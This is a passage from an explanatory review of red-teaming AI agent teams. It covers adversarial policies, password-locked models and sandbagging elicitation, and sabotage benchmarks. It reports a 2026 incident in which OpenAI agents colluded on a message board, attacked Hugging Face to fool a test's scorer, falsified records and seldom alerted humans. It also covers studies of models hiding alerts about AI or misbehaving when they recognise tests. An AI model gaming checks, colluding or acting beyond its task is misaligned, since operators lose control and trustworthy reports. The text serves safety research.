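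In rounds five, six and eight of the arms race, the attacker did badly against the KataGo version it had trained to beat, so those versions looked fairly robust. The attacker from round nine, which had trained for longer, beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the versions they faced were no safer than the final one. A developer who had stopped after round eight could have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

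Training the last attacker took 26% of the compute that had gone into the program it attacked, and training the separate attacker took less than 5%. These percentages are relative to the program's whole training, including the years before the arms race. Within the arms race itself, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less compute.

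These results describe networks from 2022 to 2024 and do not measure today's Go programs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for game settings in which a fixed policy fails, without training an attacker. This is faster than training an opponent, but it does not show whether a player could bring those settings about.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) applies trained adversaries to groups that share the benefits of cooperation. Some members become free-riders, which try to take more than their share. The paper measures their gain as a ratio, where values near 1 mean little gain. The ratio was about 1.2 to 1.5 for groups that had trained against a free-rider that kept learning, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for groups that had trained against a fixed one. A single free-rider did best, because there was less left to take when there were several.

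A free-rider needs the others to keep producing, so unlike a saboteur that wants the team to fail, it has a reason not to ruin the group.

### An adversary that stops working

Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An attacker that stopped playing would lose, so it has to find a real weakness in its opponent. In a cooperative game, the members of a team share a score, and an adversary rewarded for lowering that score can do so by refusing to work. Its teammates can't do anything about that, and the developers learn only that the team needed its help. Gleave, Dennis and their co-authors studied only zero-sum games for a similar reason, since even the best policy in a cooperative game may be exploitable.

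Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game. They illustrate it with a small payoff table, and the table below has the same structure with an invented story. One agent writes dates into a file and another reads them. Both receive the score in the cell.

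| | Reader expects day first | Reader expects month first | Reader deletes the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer puts day first | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Writer puts month first | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the writer always writes dates with the day first and the reader is the adversary. If the reader's actions are unrestricted, it deletes the file and the score is −1. The writer would also have scored −1 with the month first, so it can't improve its score against this attack by changing the order.

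Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning its behaviour must be the best response to at least one partner it could have had. Deleting the file fails this requirement because it is the worst choice with either kind of writer. Expecting the month first meets the requirement because it is the best response to a writer that puts the month first. The restricted adversary therefore expects the month first, and the score is 0. This attack does less harm than deletion, but it exposes a real weakness in the writer, which relies on a convention its partner may not share.

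The writer can now improve its worst case by choosing the format at random. If it puts the day first with probability q, it scores q on average with a day-first reader and 1 − q with a month-first reader. The lower of these scores is highest at q = 0.5, where the writer averages 0.5 against any rational reader. Against a reader who deletes the file, it scores −1 whatever q is. A real developer would probably write the month as a word instead. The table doesn't include that option, but the restricted attack would suggest it.

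In symbols, let O(p) be the adversary's goal, such as a low score for the writer. The requirement changes the search to

maximise O(p), subject to: p is a best response to some partner p′.

The partner p′ can differ from the partner the adversary actually faces. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, because the attack that hurts the victim most is also the attacker's best response to that victim. The attackers that beat KataGo were therefore trained toward play that is rational in this sense.

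Training with many partners is another way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar conventions, but it usually improves average performance, not worst-case performance. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes the established method, which trains an agent to maximize its average score with partners drawn at random from a fixed group. If 99 of 100 readers expect the day first, the writer in the example does best on average by always putting the day first, but scores 0 with the remaining reader. In a longer game, such an agent can at least adapt as it learns its partner's habits.

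### How rational policy gradient finds the adversary

Checking every possible partner would be impossible in all but the smallest games. Rational policy gradient, the training method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, gives the adversary a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns to cooperate with the manipulator, and the manipulator tries to teach it habits that will cause trouble with the victim. One round of training goes as follows:

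1. The program makes a temporary copy of the adversary. The copy plays with the manipulator and takes a few learning steps towards a higher shared score.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim, which shows how much harm the new habits would do.
3. The program calculates how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have changed what the copy learned, and so changed the harm. It adjusts the manipulator in the direction that increases the harm.
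4. The real adversary takes one learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

After many rounds, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary. In the date example, the manipulator would start putting the month first, and the reader would learn to expect that and then fail with a writer who puts the day first. The manipulator can't train the reader to delete files, because deleting files is never a good strategy with any partner.

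The formal requirement has a gap, because a reader could work perfectly with a partner that starts with a secret signal and delete the file whenever the signal is missing. That reader is still a best response to this partner, since the deletion never happens when they play together. Lauffer and colleagues add a safeguard that should help, in which the adversary also plays some practice games with the victim and earns a small reward for cooperating. They introduced these games so that the manipulator couldn't cause harm merely by leaving the adversary unprepared for its real partner.

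### Coins and kitchens

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in several small games. In one, two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward when their colours match. In the version used for the attacks, neither agent can see where the other is. The table shows the average score of four victims, each trained in a different way. The attack on score searches for the rational partner with whom the victim does worst, while the attack on regret searches for one with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well.

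| How the victim was trained | End of training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack on score | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary (score) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary (regret) | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attacker reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results don't show which victims are robust. Training against an unrestricted adversary also failed, because the victim never learned to score. Victims that trained against rational adversaries kept a score of at least 0.72 under both rational attacks.

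Lauffer and colleagues write that both rational attacks can find weaknesses. But against the victim trained with copies of itself, the attack on score found almost none, while the attack on regret lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.16. Both attacks were supposed to search among rational partners, so the attack on score should have found a partner at least as harmful, but it evidently got stuck. Restricting the search to rational partners makes the worst case more informative but doesn't make the search better at finding it.

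In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. A cook that had trained with copies of itself scored 240 with such a copy and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The cook had learned to expect its partner to move around the kitchen clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, each waited for the other to move out of the way, and they delivered almost no dishes. An adversary that refused to cook would have done about as much damage, but it would not have revealed that the cook couldn't cope with a partner who moved the other way.

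Self-sabotage had also distorted earlier research on the diversity of strategies. Some methods train a pair of agents to do well with their own copies and badly with each other, assuming that a low joint score means they have found different strategies. With one such method, agents scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with each other. They kept the joint score low by standing in front of the plates so that their partner couldn't serve anything. When Lauffer and colleagues added their requirement, the agents scored 240 in both cases. They conclude that low scores in this kitchen come only from sabotage. That seems too strong, because their own counterclockwise adversary also produced a very low score. More likely, agents in this kitchen can easily adapt to each other if their training requires it, and the cook trained only with copies of itself never had to adapt.

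These games are all small, with two players and a score that a program can calculate immediately. The method must also work out how one agent's behaviour changes another agent's learning, which would take a great deal of compute for language models. Ju and colleagues did train a language-model adversary, but its task was to argue for a wrong answer, which already ruled out staying silent.

### A worst case needs a stated constraint

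If the rules allow an adversary to stop working, the worst case, D*, may be the loss of the whole score in any team that depends on every member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming team scores 80 and one agent writes the code that handles payments. If that agent deletes its code, the team loses all 80 points, which shows that it needs the payment code. If the agent must deliver code that passes its own tests, the worst attack might cause a loss of 25, perhaps by returning amounts in a currency that the next agent doesn't expect. That loss would show that a check is missing between the two agents.

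Rationality is only one possible constraint, and it doesn't require the adversary to be useful to its actual team. The counterclockwise cook was rational but served almost nothing. If an adversary is supposed to keep doing its assigned work, evaluators have to add that requirement separately, for example by setting a minimum quality for the agent's own output. Lauffer and colleagues mention another approach, from 2025, that restricts the adversary to behavior a generative model produces. This approach covers only partners that resemble the model's training examples, so it would miss attacks unlike any of them.

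A real saboteur might just stop working. The Byzantine agents in the consensus game blocked agreement in much the same way, and this seriously harms a team that can't replace a member quickly. Evaluators can easily test for this harm without a red team, by removing the agent or having it return nothing. They can report the resulting loss separately and use the red team for attacks by an agent that still appears to do its job, which a supervisor is less likely to notice.

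The constraint on the adversary affects how safe a team appears, and a developer could make a fragile team look robust by forbidding the most damaging attacks. Reports should therefore always give the constraint alongside the harm figure, with a reason to think a real adversary would have to follow it too.

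## Whether prompting reaches what a model can do

The attackers that beat KataGo were trained from scratch, but a red team that attacks a team of language-model agents usually starts with a finished model. Its attack can be no stronger than what it gets out of that model. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show the full extent of an ability. When a team withstands an attack, evaluators can't tell from the team's score whether the saboteur's model lacked the skill or the prompt failed to bring it out.

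### Models with a known hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied elicitation with models whose full ability they knew in advance. They trained a model to answer well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Natural cases of failed elicitation would have been more realistic, but researchers know of only a few.

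For the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to copy the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model whenever the password was missing. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, MMLU multiple-choice questions, and explaining the mistake in faulty code. They used different problems for locking, elicitation and the final measurement, so no method could succeed by memorising answers.

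They count an ability as the model's own if some reasonable prompt can bring it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability.

The lock gives elicitation a scale:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

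Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it. A prompt that raises the score to 35% has recovered a quarter of the hidden ability. A researcher who didn't know the score with the password would see only a 15-point improvement and might mistake 35% for the model's limit. Experiments with prompted adversaries have no equivalent of the password score, so researchers can't tell what share of the model's sabotage skill the prompts drew out.

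### Demonstrations, rewards and prompts

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked with very little data. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns so little from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and fine-tuning on one subject often helped with subjects that had different passwords.

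How well the method worked depended on the quality of the demonstrations. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. On the code explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap, but demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed it.

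Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but a program can check one. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the model made 640 attempts and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced hardly any correct answers to reward.

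The model's initial success rate matters. If one attempt in 100 is correct, a round yields about six correct answers, which make up a tenth of the training examples instead of a hundredth. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, about 94% of rounds yield no correct answers, and in those rounds the model trains only on incorrect ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues hardly tested prompting. They trained the locked model to answer ordinary prompts poorly, and it did so on MMLU even though each prompt included a worked example with the correct answer. They describe their models as a poor test of prompting methods, since they made no special effort to make the lock resist clever prompts. Their experiments therefore show that training can draw out good answers when a plain prompt fails, but not how well the best prompt would do.

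*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods more directly. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. The study recommended fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing prompting and fine-tuning methods worked better when combined with information about which internal parts of a model behave differently while it underperforms.

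*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) also offers theoretical support for prompting, with a proof that a prompt can approximate the effect of fine-tuning, given unlimited computing and access to the fine-tuning data. Under those conditions, a red team would still need the same good examples for prompting as for fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues tested fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions (above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password). On a harder lock designed to resist elicitation, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, even though the model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four points of the original model's. A score after fine-tuning is therefore also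 a lower bound on what a model can do, although on ordinary locks it was very close to the model's actual ability.

The choice of measurement can also make elicitation look more successful than it was. Le and colleagues' own method sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers properly. On a published model with the harder lock, it seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they scored only which answer the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%. A saboteur in a team must write whole messages that its teammates will accept, so a multiple-choice test of its knowledge could badly overstate what the red team has elicited.

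### Is a locked model a fair stand-in?

The main objection is that a locked model is artificial. Its designers gave it a simple rule, while a model that holds back on its own, or just responds badly to a prompt, may do so for more complicated reasons. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes a model's existing abilities only slightly and that further training can revive them. If a lock also changes the model only slightly, it may be unusually easy to undo.

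Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small models that learned a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still few. A difference in the kind of lock can matter more. Le and colleagues fitted their method to models whose prompts told them to answer wrongly, then applied it to password-locked models, where it recovered about 0%. When they fitted and applied it to the same kind of lock, it recovered nearly everything.

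The objection is especially strong for saboteurs. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their strong models on the hidden task, which probably made good performance easier to restore. They warn that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures, where nobody has suppressed the model's performance. When a prompted saboteur performs badly, it is usually an ordinary failure of this kind. Few models have had any training in misleading a team, so one demonstration of good sabotage would probably help much less than one demonstration of good programming did.

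Locked models are still useful because they are one of the few settings where researchers know what a model can do. Ju and colleagues' trained debate adversary did far more harm than a prompted one, which shows that the prompt fell short, but nobody knows how much harm training also failed to bring out. With a locked model, researchers can measure how much an elicitation method misses. They can fairly reject a method that fails on an ordinary password lock. A method that passes is worth trying elsewhere, but its 100% score doesn't show that it would fully recover a skill at sabotage. In a closer test, researchers would train a model to mislead a simulated team only when it sees a password, and then ask a red team to recover the skill.

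### Refusal, lack of skill and loss of the instruction

A prompted saboteur can be weak for three reasons. It may refuse the role. It may accept the role but perform poorly, either because the model lacks the skill or because the prompt fails to elicit it. Or it may start well but stop following the instruction over a long exchange, as the GPT-3.5 saboteur did when it began correcting its mistakes at its teammates' request.

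In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks on agent teams end in refusal. Their benchmark has teams of four agents with simulated tools in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, all well behind current ones, in up to five team structures. In three of the attacks, they rewrote the instructions of one or two agents. In the first, a single agent gives false or nonsensical output. They call this agent Byzantine, a much narrower use of the word than in distributed computing. In the second, two agents collude towards a harmful goal, and in the third, two agents contradict each other.

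The table shows the average outcome over 44 combinations of model and team organisation, calculated from the scores that Kavathekar and colleagues report. Each combination faced 50 attacks of each kind.

| Attack | Open refusal | Failed without refusal | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gives false output | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| Two agents collude | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 1% | 79% | 19% |

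Fewer than 1 in 50 failed attacks ended in an open refusal. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rates, refusing 8% to 24% of these attacks in teams built with CrewAI, a software framework for agents. No other combination exceeded 8%. The same models could refuse much more often when the harmful order came from the user. In one CrewAI set-up, GPT-4o refused 78% of the attacks that added a malicious order to the user's request, but none of the three kinds of sabotage in the table. The orders also differed, so where they appeared may not explain the whole difference.

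These figures suggest that refusal is often the smaller obstacle, but they count only open refusals by the team, so an agent that quietly did its honest job would appear as a failed attack. A language model judged the outcomes, and its F1 scores against human labels on these three attacks were 75% to 90%, where 100% is perfect agreement. Collusion counted as a success only if both agents carried out their part. At least one of them did so in 10% to 48% of attacks, depending on the model and the team.

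The middle column mixes several kinds of failure. Some saboteurs may have lacked skill, some may have lost track of the instruction, and some may have done their best against teammates who resisted. The scores don't separate these cases, so *TAMAS* can show that refusal was rare but not which other causes were common.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an agent that used only persuasion. It failed in every setting with every model, and they suggest that current agents are fairly robust to persuasion. A weak persuader would explain this result equally well, and the same is true of the low rates of persuasion in some of the debate experiments.

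### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the saboteur refuses, the red team can use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or give the role to another model. This may add very little harm if refusals are rare. Suppose a saboteur lowers a team's score by 5 points on average, and 1% of runs end in refusals that do no harm. If those runs would otherwise have done as much harm as the rest, removing every refusal raises the average loss to about 5.05 points. If 24% of runs ended in refusals and the average loss were still 5 points, removing them would raise it to about 6.6.

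If a model lacks skill, a red team can give it practice and training, or use a stronger model if the skill is beyond it. Expert demonstrations of sabotage in agent teams are scarce, so reinforcement learning suits this training better, with the red team rewarding the model for every point the agent team loses. But reinforcement learning can't start unless the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few mediocre demonstrations made reinforcement learning much easier. A red team could write such demonstrations itself, using simple attacks like the handwritten tactics from the debate experiments.

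Training may also teach the model something new, in which case the saboteur no longer shows what the original model could do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate teaching from elicitation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a possible practical test, which limits how much of the model the training can change. Google's Gemma 3 27B already tended to express distress, and training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on brought this out about as strongly as training all of the add-on's parameters. Behaviours that the researchers had no reason to expect in the model, such as answering English questions in Greek, needed at least 25%.

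If a red team's training taught the model new skills, the resulting attack can still count towards the worst case, provided the rules allow trained policies. The attack may also give a more cautious estimate of the harm the original model could do. The only mistake would be to claim that the original model already had those skills.

If the saboteur loses track of its instruction, training it to argue better may not help. The red team can repeat the instruction before every message, much as Amayuelas and colleagues reminded their adversary after each round. It can also keep the plan in an ordinary program that prompts the model for one piece of sabotage at a time. Fine-tuning might also help because it changes the model itself, whereas an instruction in the prompt competes with everything teammates say later.

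Red teams can use a simple test to tell whether a saboteur fails because it lacks the skill or because its instruction no longer affects its output. They ask the saboteur to write a single message, with the instruction directly before it, and check whether the message contains a believable error. They then make the same request at the end of a long conversation. A saboteur that fails both times probably lacks the skill or needs better elicitation. If it fails only after the conversation, the instruction has probably stopped affecting its output. Neither version involves live teammates, so their resistance can't affect the result.

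## Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

A prompted saboteur is told to misbehave, and sometimes still fails. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company although no human had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt, who also led the study of password-locked models, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

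### From one message to 1,200 agents

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into a program by using one specified flaw. Under their instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in a system they shared, and on the evening of 8 July one of them used that system to ask for help.

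Three hours after this message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the improvised board. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

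The agents' largest shared project was to fool the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find information there about the scoring program. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent showed that an attack could work, the share rose above 90% within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. About 700 agents took part in all, some perhaps only briefly.

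### A coordinator with a tenth of the assignments

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder shared its notes, and the newcomer started assigning work to other agents, which often delegated parts of it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy with the newcomer as its boss.

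The figures suggest something looser. The newcomer sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over the periods when it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It sent some assignments related to the attack, but other agents led the attack. Wijk and colleagues caution that the percentages compare counts from two different ways of classifying messages.

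The agents also developed rules, such as naming an owner for shared work, asking others to hold off, and allowing a veto. These rules did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures help only if recipients check them, and at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

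### Motives, refusals and sacrifices

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. The table shows the reasons it found, and one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
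| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified understanding the scoring program as the main motive of about 60% of the agents. The agents apparently wanted to understand it because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents had worked out the right answers within hours of the first message and could have passed by submitting them.

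The magazine Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found it striking that the agents put collective efforts before individual goals. But only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Most seem to have expected to gain something useful for their own task. Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and the investigators didn't notice any that used others' work without contributing.

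Some agents also risked their own results by carrying out experiments on the test that could ruin their runs. Recruiters therefore looked for volunteers with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them. When one agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer to its task and the scoring program would disqualify it anyway. The first agent then seems to have agreed.

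Such volunteers gave up little, given what they believed. But the check they feared did not exist, so some of them may have given up runs that could have passed. Not every agent put the group first. One agent proposed a kind of experiment but withdrew its own version shortly before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

Refusals were rare, even though many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part and another that avoided the most destructive actions but continued with the rest. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and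 none did. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### How far the evidence goes

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model missed a large amount of data for an early chart and once invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no case of this.

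The size of the group is the most reliable finding because it comes mainly from text searches. The count of 700 attackers and the description of their motives depend on the model's reading, and the investigators had no time to check the motives in detail. An earlier draft relied on about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, but the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

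OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or the use of similar boards during training since May. This leaves a gap, because one researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Training may therefore have encouraged the teamwork behind the attack, even though nobody asked for the attack itself.

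### Collusion against a test

*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, treats collusion as a coalition of agents pursuing a secondary goal at the expense of the joint one. The OpenAI agents fit only part of this description. They colluded against the rules of a test, but OpenAI had given them separate tasks rather than a joint one, so they had no team to sabotage.

The incident therefore gives no value for D(p), the harm a saboteur does to its team, and it doesn't make the losses measured by Huang and colleagues or Xie and colleagues any more or less credible. It is relevant to the design of such experiments, which usually put one traitor, fixed from the start and wanting the team to fail, among agents that stay honest. On the message board, the number of agents breaking the rules grew from a few to hundreds in about three days. They recruited one another, and they generally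 wanted the group to succeed. Most of the agents that could have objected joined in. Such recruitment would also undermine the classical guarantees for Byzantine agents, which hold only if the number of those agents stays within a limit.

However, the 90% joining rate doesn't apply to sabotage. The agents joined a project that was presented as a way to help them pass, while a saboteur that asked its teammates to ruin their shared work would have nothing to offer them. It might persuade more of them by offering a shortcut. Suppose automated tests decide a programming team's score, and one agent proposes altering the tests so that faulty code passes. Its teammates might agree because the score would rise. An experiment that measured D(p) by that score would record negative harm, even though the operator had received broken software.

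Experiments need to measure what agents do as well as what they write. *Colosseum* found that when researchers gave them a secret channel, most of the models it tested tended to collude without being told to. But agents that planned collusion in their messages often chose actions that weren't collusive. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, hundreds of agents acted on their plans.

### What changes the odds

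A single incident can't show which conditions make misbehaviour more likely. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied such conditions in an experiment, *Propensity Inference* (April 2026). They collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces.

Each workplace gave a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, which means acting on its own against norms or human intentions. An assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide one recommending that the company discontinue the AI. A spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI. A model reviewing transcripts from copies of itself could recommend deployment even though the transcripts showed cheating.

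The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They call six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent that calculates how to reach a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or another threat
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the misbehaviour would work
- whether its reasoning is private

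The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, and the amount of irrelevant material. The researchers then fitted a model in which

odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Here b sets the starting level for a given language model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one factor. A factor therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the starting level. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to about 50%.

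The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about independence. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Strategic and non-strategic factors had about equal explanatory power overall. For most of the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors' share of that power was between 30% and 70%, and the researchers say it is unclear what to infer from that range.

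Goal conflict had especially large effects on the Claude 4.5 models, mostly in a workplace scenario where the user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models often asked for clarification when they should have sent the email. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but it could have been ordinary caution rather than a sign of a hostile motive.

Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models did not weigh consequences closely, though the models may have overlooked the hints about whether it would work, which were subtler than those about threats and conflicts. The incident at OpenAI looks similar, since agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. A red team keeps only what works in its attack policy, so copying spontaneous misbehaviour would probably make a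 weak worst-case adversary.

The study does not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. In the first versions of the workplaces, the researchers typically saw no misbehaviour, so they changed the workplaces until some appeared. In the final data, 21% of runs contained unsanctioned behaviour, with rates from 5% to 51% depending on the workplace. These figures reflect those changes and the researchers' decision to oversample conditions they expected to cause trouble.

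Such tuning can also distort comparisons. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers had picked a version with an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

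Claude Opus 4.5 did nothing unsanctioned in nine of the 11 workplaces, but one of those nine had only 182 runs. A count of zero there is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

### Worst case and frequency

The worst case, D*, is the same for a model that attacks every day and for one that never would, so it contains no information about frequency. A frequency, in turn, counts large and small acts alike. If a model misbehaves in a share m of its tasks and does no harm in the rest, the two combine as

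average harm ≤ m × D*.

Suppose two models could fill the same role in a team, where the worst possible loss is 30 points. The first misbehaves in 10% of tasks and loses the team 1 point each time. The second misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks and loses the team 30 points each time. The first misbehaves 100 times as often, but its average loss per task is only about three times as large (0.1 points against 0.03). An operator who could survive many small losses but no large one should still prefer the first, although the frequencies alone would favour the second. A worst-case test would measure a loss of 30 points for both.

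Measured frequencies also miss rare acts. If a model did something once in ten million tasks, there would be about a 6% chance of it occurring in an experiment with 628,653 runs, but it would occur about once a day in a service that handled ten million tasks daily. A red team can look for the act directly, but finding it doesn't show how rare it is.

The July incident doesn't give a usable frequency either. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. But the 700 attackers were 3.5% of all the agents launched if OpenAI launched 20,000 (an assumed figure, since the report gives only "tens of thousands"). Most of the others never found the board, so nobody knows what they would have done there.

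The agents also influenced one another, which an average attack rate does not show. If each of 1,200 agents attacked with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest, a typical run would have about 12 attackers. The average would be the same if 700 agents attacked together in one run out of 58 and none attacked in the others. Only the second pattern produces an attack on the scale of July's, and researchers could not tell the two patterns apart by testing agents one at a time.

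### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' ability to recognise tests, points out that this ability can make a model's measured propensity to misbehave too low or too high. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it expects no consequences in a simulation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and recognises half of all tests. If it behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises, the measured rate is 1%. If it misbehaves in 10% of them, the measured rate is 6%.

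Comparing two conditions does not remove the error if one of them looks more like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict multiplied the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would voice suspicion by up to about 2. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the model is suspicious in 30% of runs without a conflict and 46% with one, and never misbehaves when suspicious. In the remaining runs, it misbehaves 5% of the time without a conflict and 10% with one. The measured rates are then 3.5% and 5.4%, an increase of only about half, even though the conflict doubles misbehaviour in the runs where the model is not suspicious.

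Researchers have not settled how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two contrasting results. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that a large effect is possible. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its remarks are an imperfect measure of recognition.

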